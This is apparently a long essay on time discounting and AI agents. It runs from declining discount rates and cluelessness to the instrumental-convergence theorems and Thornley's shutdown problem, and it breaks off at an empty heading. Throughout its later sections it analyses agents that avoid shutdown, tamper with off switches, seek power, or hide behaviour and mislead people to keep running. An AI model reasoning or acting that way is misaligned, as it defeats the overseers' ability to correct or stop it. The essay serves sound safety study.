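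Not everyone accepts that a thoughtful agent should be consistent in Strotz's sense. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that truly forward-looking agents are necessarily inconsistent, because they care about their overall wellbeing in every future period, including how they will then feel about what is still to come. Suppose an agent weights its overall wellbeing k steps ahead by 0.4ᵏ. Pleasure two steps ahead counts directly, with a weight of 0.16, and again through its effect on wellbeing one step ahead, which adds another 0.16. The weights on pleasure are therefore 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. The first step of delay reduces the weight by 60% and each later step by only 20%, which is enough to produce preference reversals.

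### Danger works like impatience

An agent with no pure time preference may still give distant benefits little weight, because they may never arrive. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* describes a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may eat them first. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, the bird should discount the berries exponentially at the crows' arrival rate. Similarly, a constant hazard h per step changes an agent's discount factor from γ to γ(1 − h), so a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) that faces a 1% hazard ranks delayed rewards like a safe agent with γ = 0.99.

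The two agents' incentives differ if an agent can reduce the hazard it faces. With a reward of 1 at each step, both futures are worth 100. Halving the hazard would double the value of the patient agent's future, while the safe agent has no hazard to reduce. This difference matters when the hazard is the agent's own shutdown.

*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to humanity. It treats the risk of extinction as a discount rate and concludes that efforts to prevent it get too much weight relative to global health. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would leave humanity an expected future of only about 1,000 years. But nobody knows that the risk will stay constant, and an unknown rate behaves quite differently from a known one.

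### What an unknown rate does

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value distant benefits when we don't know what the return on capital will be by then. He proposed averaging the discount factors, which are the weights given to future benefits, instead of the discount rates. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7% a year, with even odds, and will stay the same forever. The average rate is 4%, but with continuous compounding, the single rate that matches the average weight falls from about 4% for the near future toward 1% for the far future.

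| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent single rate | Weight at a fixed 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% | 0.670 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% | 0.018 |
| 300 | 0.050 | less than 0.000000001 | 0.025 | 1.2% | 0.000006 |

After a century the 7% case contributes almost nothing, so the average weight is about half the weight at 1%. From then on the average weight falls at close to 1% a year. A benefit 300 years away has about 4,000 times the weight it would have at a fixed 4%. Weitzman proved that the equivalent rate always ends up at the lowest rate whose probability is above zero.

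The result holds only if rates persist. If a coin toss picked 1% or 7% afresh each year, high and low years would even out and the equivalent rate would stay just under 4% forever. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) makes persistence an explicit condition and uses two centuries of American interest rates to estimate the size of the effect. Christian Gollier raised a different problem, that averaging an investment's future value instead of a future sum's present value points to the *highest* rate. He and Weitzman later resolved the puzzle in favour of declining rates by allowing for how much an extra pound is worth in each scenario. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, the UK and France both use declining rates in public decisions.

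The same averaging applies to the risk of extinction. A reply to *The discount rate is not zero* uses Weitzman's reasoning to argue that civilisation may well reach a stable state in which this risk is very low. If the chance of that is 50%, the weight given to the far future falls by about half and then hardly falls further.

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows that uncertainty about a hazard rate can produce the hyperbolic curve that psychologists find in experiments. An agent that doesn't know the hazard rate should weight each possible rate by its probability. If those probabilities follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that a reward survives for t steps is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

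The formula that made the fishery manager break its plan doesn't have that effect when it comes from uncertainty about a risk. Suppose the manager is perfectly patient and discounts later catches only because poachers might take the shoal first. It doesn't know how active the poachers are, and its beliefs imply a 1/(1 + t) chance that the shoal lasts t seasons. In season 0 it assigns the two catches the same values as the hyperbolic manager, 0.91 and 1.15. If the shoal is still there in season 10, the poachers are probably not very active. The chance that the shoal lasts two more seasons is now 11/13, so waiting is worth 12.7 and the manager waits. Dasgupta and Maskin criticize Sozou's theory as an explanation of human reversals because it implies that an agent that survives should become more patient, whereas people who raid their savings become less patient.

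Their own explanation is that rewards sometimes come early. A blackbird may choose the bush with the richer but later berries partly because they could ripen ahead of time. As the days pass and they don't, that chance shrinks, and it makes sense for the bird to switch to the bush that will ripen sooner. Such a change of mind responds to new information and doesn't need correcting, so a reversal alone doesn't show that an agent would benefit from binding itself to its original choice.

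Uncertainty about the hazard can't make an agent more patient than its own γ allows. If an agent has a pure time preference of 5% a year and believes that the hazard is either 0 or 6%, its equivalent rate declines towards 5% but never below it. A benefit 300 years away then has a weight of at most 0.0000003. Only uncertainty about the pure rate could lower the equivalent rate further. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* finds that the present cost of climate damage can approach infinity if there is even a tiny probability that the right pure rate is close to zero. That argument could influence a government that is unsure how much it *ought* to care about posterity, but it doesn't apply to a system whose designers have fixed its γ.

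### Effects that nobody can foresee

An agent gains little by giving weight to the far future if it can't tell which of its acts would improve that future. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across a road. The delay slightly changes when other people travel and meet, and so which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then among the effects of the help. Greaves denies that such effects fade over time. She also denies that they reliably cancel out, because the typical size of a sum of n independent effects grows with √n. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out for the best.

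Greaves argues that an agent can still choose sensibly by comparing expected values. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and the agent has no more reason to expect one than the other. These possibilities add nothing to the difference in expected value, so the benefit to the old lady determines which choice is better. The philosopher James Lenman objects that this argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when our evidence doesn't favour either. Applied without restriction, the principle leads to contradictions. If we know nothing about a book's colour, the probability that it is red is one half when we divide the cases into red and not red, but much smaller when we list every colour. Greaves thinks the principle is still sound in cases as symmetrical as the old lady's.

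Where that symmetry holds, uncertainty about the far future gives an agent no reason to preserve anything or to destroy it. The far future matters to the choice only when an act shifts the odds in a known direction, as driving a species extinct does by certainly removing every later use of it. But most irreversible acts, like building the harbour, have systematic effects, both good and bad, that we may have no good way to weigh. Greaves believes that the principle of indifference can't help in these complex cases and that we really are clueless about them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse.

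A comment on another forum post, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, offers two replies. The first is that rational agents should always have a definite best estimate, however weak their evidence. The second is that the same doubts would apply to decisions about one's own life, which people make anyway. The second reply is a good reason not to let doubt stop all decisions, but people can correct their career plans as they see the results, and they won't see how their choices affect the year 3000.

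Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quantifies the objection. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would bring about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent a catastrophic pandemic. The research might make a lasting difference, but later events could undo it. Tarsney treats this risk as an additional discount rate on the research's effect. He finds that the long-term option is robustly better if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions its advantage depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

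Under Weitzman's averaging, an unlikely scenario can account for most of the expected value. Suppose an act brings a benefit of 1 each year until something cancels it. An agent is 99% sure that the yearly chance of cancellation is 1%, and thinks there is a 1% probability that it is one in 100,000. The likely case contributes 99 to the expected total and the unlikely case contributes 1,000, so more than 90% of the value comes from a scenario that the agent considers almost certainly false. It is disputed whether a rational agent has to follow such a calculation, and an agent can refuse to without having any time preference.

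### Which agents have to care

Discounting the far future is not irrational in general. An agent that discounts exponentially with a low discount factor (γ) can consistently ignore the far future. It will resist becoming more patient, and learning how uncertain the future is will not make it more patient.

An agent that discounts the future only because of danger would be mistaken to dismiss the far future just because the average danger is high. Most of the far future's value lies in the cases where the danger turns out to be low. The agent needs to consider what its actions would change in those cases, though sometimes it won't be able to foresee any effect.

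The moral argument against discounting, that people matter equally whenever they live, is strong, but a system can reason flawlessly without accepting it. Designers who want an AI to respect later generations therefore have to give those generations weight in its goals, rather than rely on it to discover the obligation by reasoning.

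## Do far-sighted agents keep more options open, whatever their goals?

Designers may know a system's discount factor without knowing what goals it has learned. Some researchers think part of its behaviour is still predictable. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful, a thesis he called instrumental convergence. Survival is the usual example, because an agent can do little for any goal after someone switches it off.

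Turner and colleagues formalised part of this thesis. They proved that in certain Markov decision processes, the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open, and that an agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to avoid shutdown. These results are weaker than they sound, because "most" has a technical meaning and the shutdown result assumes that the agent values future rewards as much as immediate ones.

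### Measuring an agent's power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is why their measure POWER averages over many reward functions. At a state s, with R standing for a reward function, the full formula is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being at s now, because the agent can't change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remainder into an average per step, so POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

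The paper gives POWER for three example states, assuming that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. We can picture these states as fisheries if the reward depends only on the state of the water, not on the catch.

| Example | POWER | γ near 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty sea, which stays empty | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A healthy stock that the manager can keep healthy or thin out every other season, but can't wipe out | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
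| Two fishing grounds, with the manager free to stay in either | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. The manager of the empty sea has to accept that state's reward, while the manager with two grounds can always settle in the better one. The manager of the healthy stock can also get the better of two rewards in the next season. But if it prefers a thin stock, it has to return to a healthy one every other season, so its POWER falls as γ rises.

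All of this power, like the options counted earlier, belongs to the manager and not to the villagers.

Patience also affects how much a reversible move matters. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards are between 0 and 1. The difference is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Nearly all large changes in a very patient agent's power therefore come from moves that it can't quickly undo.

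### What "most reward functions" means

The central argument works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent is at a fork. If it goes left, it passes through state L and ends up permanently in state A. If it goes right, it passes through state R and can then choose between two permanent states, B and C.

If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of L and R, and those of A and B, gives one that makes going right strictly better. After the swap, going right offers exactly what going left offered before. Going left offers what the agent could previously have got by passing through R to B, which was worse.

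In this way, every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Some reward functions that favour right, such as one that gives a reward only at C, have no partner that favours left. So reward functions favour right at least as often as left.

To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour right if, for every starting function, at least as many entries on the list strictly favour right as strictly favour left. An even split therefore counts as "most". The count gives every reassignment equal weight, though the paper acknowledges that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

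In the marsh example, the agent waited because it expected news about what the marsh was worth. In this argument, the agent knows its reward function exactly, and it goes right if the state it likes best is there. Only an outside observer is uncertain, and the theorems describe what that observer should expect.

### Where the discount factor enters

At γ = 0, the agent at the fork compares only L and R. If the rewards of all states are independent and follow the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher, so the preference for the side with more options disappears. (The POWER of L and R can still differ at γ = 0, because POWER at a state counts the rewards that come after it.)

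The swapping argument works for every γ, but only if the two sides match step for step. It worked at the fork because A and B are equally far away. If the agent had to pass through one more state before reaching B and C, no swap could make the right side offer what the left side had offered. Turner and colleagues have two general results of this kind, which show that states with more options usually have more POWER and that actions leading to more options are usually optimal. They describe the symmetries that both results need as "hard-to-satisfy". For example, they suggest applying the results to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. The robot will tend not to break the vase immediately, since that would only reduce what it can do later.

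The paper's main theorem needs a looser match because it covers only perfectly patient agents. Such an agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future (γ = 1). A finite delay doesn't change this average, so only the states or cycles of states in which the agent can settle matter. If one set of these contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the rest, the larger set contains the best choice for at least as many reward functions as the smaller one.

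The result about shutdown follows from this theorem. Designers often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises average reward tends not to settle in any one particular state if it could settle elsewhere, so it tends to avoid shutdown. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. If we keep the game's rules but replace the score with arbitrary rewards, most reward functions still make it best not to die immediately, because a living player can settle in thousands of other states and cycles.

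This comparison is between one state and all the alternatives combined, which matters in the original fishery, where the manager can keep the stock healthy, alternate between healthy and thin, or empty the sea. Suppose the three states have independent random rewards between 0 and 1. Across random draws of the rewards, a perfectly patient manager does best by emptying the sea in 5/12 of cases, keeping the stock healthy in 1/3 and alternating in 1/4. Emptying the sea is less common than the other two choices combined, as the result requires, but more common than either alone. At γ = 0, the manager would empty the sea in only 1/3 of cases, because each state is equally likely to offer the best next reward. Patience makes the irreversible act more common here because a patient manager gains less from a thin stock that it can't maintain.

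Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether the actions that are usually optimal at γ = 1 are also usually optimal when γ is close to 1, although they conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

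### How patient is patient enough?

A simple calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows roughly how close to 1 the discount factor needs to be. Suppose an agent can take a short branch, which leads immediately to a single permanent state such as shutdown, or a long branch, which passes through d states and then offers a choice of k permanent states. Every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

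We can express the value of each branch as a discounted average per step. For the short branch, this is a single random number between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any given value y is y. The probability that the long branch is better is therefore equal to the long branch's average value. The states along the way have a total weight of 1 − γᵈ and an average reward of 1/2. The final state has a weight of γᵈ, and the best of k random rewards averages k/(k+1). The long branch is therefore optimal with probability

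1/2 + γᵈ (k/(k+1) − 1/2).

The table gives this probability for k = 9.

| γ | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 50 | d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.639 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.862 | 0.742 | 0.554 |
| 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

When the nine alternatives are 50 steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 is almost as likely to choose the single permanent state as the branch that leads to them. An agent with γ = 0.99 chooses the branch about three times in four. The distance is irrelevant only if the agent is perfectly patient, which is why the main theorem can ignore it.

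Adding more options does little to offset impatience. With d = 50 and γ = 0.9, the probability stays below 0.503 no matter how many permanent states the long branch offers. At γ = 0.99, it can rise to just over 0.80.

The calculation also indicates how much reward an agent would give up for the extra options. Suppose the largest possible reward is 1, and taking the long branch reduces the reward at every step by a fixed amount. At γ = 0.9 and d = 50, a reduction of about 0.002 makes the two branches equally likely to be best. At γ = 0.99, the reduction would have to be about 0.24.

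### Gaining power and spending it

After taking the long branch, the agent settles in one of the nine permanent states and loses access to the other eight. The theorems predict that it will tend to go where there are many options, but they don't imply that it will keep those options open. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner compares this to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. A policy can gain as much POWER as possible at one state and then, at the next, take the action that leaves it with the least.

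The thesis also shows that the action that gains the most POWER depends on γ. At γ = 0, in a deterministic environment, that action leads to the state with the largest number of immediate successors. At higher values of γ, states further ahead matter more.

For example, suppose one room has five doors, all leading to short corridors that end in the same permanent state. Another room has two doors, each leading directly to a different permanent state. With random rewards as before, the five-door room has a POWER of 5/6 − γ/3, and the two-door room has a POWER of 2/3. An agent therefore gains more POWER by entering the five-door room if its γ is below 1/2, and by entering the two-door room if it is more patient than that.

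At γ = 1, if an agent can stay in its current state, staying is at least as POWER-seeking as any other action. The agent can still go later to any state it could go to now, and without discounting, the delay loses no value. But an agent that always stayed for this reason would never use its options, like the perfectly patient agent that never takes an improving prize. An agent with an actual goal will usually leave, unless its current state is already the best one for that goal.

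The best action therefore isn't always the one that gains the most POWER. In one environment from Turner and colleagues, an agent with γ = 1 can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the less powerful state is optimal two-thirds of the time, because the extra options are a detour for most goals. In a similar example in Turner's thesis, with γ = 0.12 and rewards skewed towards high values, a path through a less powerful state is optimal with a probability of about 0.91.

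An agent also needs to know how to reach its options. You could pick the winning lottery ticket, but you don't know which one it is, so it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go left, where it can easily find two final states, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right can each be reached by only one action, hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones. An agent that has found only the easy routes has more usable power on the left, while one that knows the whole environment has more on the right. A system that becomes better at planning may therefore start to seek power in different places, even if its γ stays the same.

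### What changes when an agent has been trained

Developers train an AI system and try to reward what they want, so its goals aren't picked at random from every possible reward function. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether an agent would still tend to avoid shutdown after training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*.

They consider every goal that would have made the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and call these the training-compatible goals. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both compatible with that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

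In their model, the trained agent enters a new state, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down or do something else. Training didn't constrain the rewards of the states the agent can now reach, so swapping those rewards always produces another training-compatible goal.

Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown the best action, and we swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent could reach and keep revisiting. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits is greater than 1, the swap makes shutdown worse than continuing.

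If n states meet this condition, each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with n different goals that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n+1) of the goals, counted in this way, therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. As γ rises, distant states become worth revisiting and n grows. If the agent can reach a state in a fixed number of steps and then never leave, that state meets the condition when it is at most 1 step away at γ = 0.5, 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

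Suppose the agent could revisit only nine states, all permanent and each 50 steps away. At γ = 0.99, all nine qualify, and at least 90% of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. At γ = 0.9, none qualifies, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the agent might still avoid shutdown to collect rewards along the way.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training selects it at random from the compatible ones, and that rewards are never negative. The last assumption matters a great deal when shutdown pays only once. An agent that can't lose anything by continuing has a reason to continue even if it has very few options. If rewards could be negative, an agent that expected losses might prefer shutdown, and more patience could strengthen that preference. The result therefore depends partly on how many more rewards the agent can collect, as well as on how many options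 it has. (Elliott Thornley's theorems about shutdown start from conditions on an agent's preferences instead of counting goals.)

Training's choice among the compatible goals could also be far from random. For example, it might favour simple goals, or goals that resemble those it rewarded in similar situations. The theorem shows that training data alone don't rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown, but it gives no evidence of how often real training produces them.

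### Do counts of goals predict what an agent will do?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we learn little about an agent from what it would do if we rearranged its values. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one than before.

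He thinks the same applies to an AI system that has learned about morality and been trained in reasonably well-chosen environments. Even if most rearrangements of its goals would favour avoiding shutdown, the system might still be unlikely to have such a goal. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

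Krakovna and Kramar's model supports a partial reply. Someone raised among other people has learned what to think about robbing old ladies, but an AI system in a new situation may face outcomes that its training never covered. Several incompatible goals could then explain its past behaviour equally well. Thorstad answers that such gaps narrow as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. As evidence, he describes asking the language model GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons.

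The refusal is good evidence that the model can identify why the plan is wrong, but weaker evidence of how a system would act over a long period, because a system can identify a moral reason without giving it much weight in its choices. Neither side's argument shows how far a trained system's goals are from random. We would have to study trained systems to find out.

Thorstad's other main objection is about what counts as an option. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

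Under the earlier assumptions about random rewards, if a perfectly patient agent could settle in any of nine permanent states outside Dreamland or 91 inside it, the best of the hundred would be in Dreamland 91% of the time. In those cases, the agent would choose to stay in Dreamland and count sheep forever. Designers could therefore solve the shutdown problem in most cases just by adding more numbers for the agent to count to.

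Thorstad gives defenders of the theorems two choices. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to prevent the danger. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they give up counting states, and can no longer conclude that agents will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is one state and the rest of the world is many.

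The reply about sophisticated agents is the more plausible one, and a defender can add that few goals depend on how many sheep a system has counted, while many depend on how it uses energy or materials. So the outside world may offer more options that matter to an agent than Dreamland does, even if Dreamland has more states. That is a reasonable assumption about the goals AI systems are likely to have, but it has to rest on evidence about those systems, because the theorems treat all states alike.

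Even if an agent wants more options, it may not be willing to do whatever it takes to get them. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent could likewise prefer to stay switched on without being willing to disempower humanity to do so. Disempowering people also might not preserve the agent's options.

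### Random goals without discounting

Philosophers have also studied instrumental convergence without discounted rewards. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices are more likely to be rational for it. In a one-off choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be better. But when a choice leads to further choices, the agent is biased towards having more choices later. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping its current desires.

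These biases make some choices more likely but don't guarantee them. If one act leads to a single outcome and another leads to a free choice between two different outcomes, the second act offers the best of the three two-thirds of the time, and the agent prefers the single outcome in the remaining third. Gallow concludes that these biases provide at best weak support for the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe. He finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, though his models don't include actions that closely resemble either.

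In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original thesis. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events, and assumes that the agent cares only about the final outcome. Each plan the agent could choose gives every possible outcome a probability. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of these probability distributions.

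Suppose one situation is more powerful than another, meaning that it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful situation, because it never does worse there and for some goals it does better. If the more powerful situation expands what the agent can do in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

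Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists can't affect what happens. If it survives, it can usually achieve nearly the same result by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Free information also never reduces what an agent can do, for the same reason that option value can't be negative. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one situation rarely offers everything that another does.

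He extends the comparison by swapping outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do with rewards. One situation can then count as more powerful than another even if the two lead to different outcomes. If it still exceeds the other in every direction after the swap, random agents are more likely to choose it. If it only contains everything in the other, they are at least as likely to choose it.

No ranking of this kind can cover every pair of situations. Suppose two situations have the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table compares an agent that is content with any outcome except one that is terrible and an agent that wants only one outcome.

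| Agent | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a situation where it can rule out an outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a situation where it can favour an outcome. We can't predict which situation an unknown agent will choose unless we know something about how easy it is to please. In such cases, no measure of power can both rank the two situations and be used to predict what agents with unknown goals will probably do.

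Tarsney thinks that the instrumental convergence thesis becomes much more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no other situation is much better than having such power, so most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. If future AI systems instead live among many others of comparable strength, pursuing power will often be risky and prevent them from getting other things they want, and the thesis may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

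His model leaves out the timing of outcomes, so it describes an agent that doesn't mind waiting. An impatient agent would have far less incentive to seek nearly absolute power if acquiring it took a long time, just as distant options mattered less to such an agent in the branch calculation.

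## How does patience change an agent's attitude to being shut down?

Turner and colleagues found that perfectly patient agents tend to avoid shutdown, because nearly all of an agent's options depend on its staying in operation. Their theorem compares how many goals favor avoiding shutdown with how many favor accepting it, but it doesn't measure how much an agent would sacrifice to keep running, or how that amount depends on its patience.

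An agent that disables its off switch protects its own options by taking away humans' option to shut it down.

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult, and concludes that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether the button is pressed.

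### Why an agent would interfere with the button

In the simplest case, humans may press the shutdown button at the next step, and the agent can make this more or less likely without setting back its other goals. Thornley's First Theorem shows that the agent will then try to prevent the press if it would rather keep running, and try to cause it if it would rather shut down.

The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes more, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that couldn't think one step ahead, but such an agent would be nearly useless.

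The Second Theorem shows why it is hard to design an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three facts, it must prefer a long life with four facts to a short life with three. Thornley pairs short lives with long ones, each yielding zero to five facts, for a total of 36 pairs. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of them, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

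This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, complete, and independent of what else is available. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's proposed remedy is to give up completeness.

### Why patience raises the price

Tampering with the button usually means giving something up, such as time the agent could have spent discovering facts, and that loss might be enough to deter the agent. The Third Theorem concerns how large a loss the agent would accept.

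Suppose a number measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. We can then write a history as a list. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the agent scores 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, and the button is pressed at the third. The theorem assumes the Second Theorem's three conditions and also that the agent cares only about these numbers and when shutdown happens.

It also requires some patience. Leaving out the steps that stay the same, the agent must have these two preferences for some positive amounts e, k and l:

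- It prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, so it will give up e now to gain ke later.
- It prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it won't take an extra e now if that costs it le later.

The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩, in which the agent continues, with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. If the agent likes continuing at least as much as shutdown, it must prefer ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, because it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. It will therefore give up e now to avoid shutdown later. If it likes shutdown at least as much as continuing, it must prefer ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. It will therefore pass up an extra e now so that someone presses the shutdown button later.

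An agent that is exactly indifferent between shutdown and ⟨i, j⟩ will give something up to avoid shutdown when the alternative is slightly better than ⟨i, j⟩, or to cause shutdown when the alternative is slightly worse.

If an agent discounts exponentially and the two steps are adjacent, k and l only have to exceed 1/γ, which is 2 at γ = 0.5 but about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. The more patient agent will therefore give up more now for the same later gain.

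In Thornley's example, a useful fact-finding agent should prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. If it gets no value from steps after shutdown, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would make it lose the 101. An agent that discounts exponentially, with a discount factor of γ per step, would give up as many as 101γ facts, which is about 91 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the 101 facts were 50 steps away instead of one, the agent with γ = 0.9 would give up only about half a fact, while the agent with γ = 0.99 would still give up about 61.

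By the same arithmetic, an agent that would lose 101 at the next step by staying in operation would give up as much as 101γ to make sure humans shut it down first.

Whether an agent tampers with its shutdown button depends on how much it would have to give up to do so. Designers could try to deter tampering by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent can hide its behaviour, mislead people, make threats or enlist other agents, and training against each method separately may leave it averse only to those methods. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it when it finds an unusually large opportunity. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will give up more to find a new method and needs a stronger aversion to hold it back.

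### A request to shut down is also information

Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the First Theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it when he tells it to.

A request to stop could change an AI system's preferences in two ways. First, an urgent request is evidence that continuing is probably more dangerous than the system thought. Second, a system that cares about what people want will distinguish between tampering with the shutdown button before they ask it to stop and tampering afterwards. Such a system violates the theorem's condition that the agent doesn't mind tampering as such.

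If the agent shares people's concerns, patience can make it more willing to shut down. Suppose it earns 1 per step, and it concludes from a shutdown request that continuing will cause an expected loss of 1,000 in 50 steps.

| γ | Value of continued rewards | Discounted loss | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 605 | −505 |

The short-sighted agent understands the warning but carries on because the harm is too distant to matter to it, while the patient agent would give up a great deal to make sure someone stops it. Thornley requires that an agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed, and would count such an attempt as a failure. Thorstad drops that requirement, since we may want an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

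He also asks a narrower question than Thornley does, which is whether agents would resist shutdown when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues that to show they would, Thornley needs to assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even when people express those preferences emphatically. This is a much stronger assumption than that agents won't always do what we want.

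This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorems alone as proof of catastrophic danger, but it is weaker for ordinary shutdowns. If a company wants to replace a working system with a cheaper one, its request isn't evidence of a disaster, and a system that cares mainly about its task may learn only that the task is about to stop. The reply also assumes that the agent treats people's judgement as informative, an idea researchers have studied in a model called the off-switch game.

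### What removing the threat is worth

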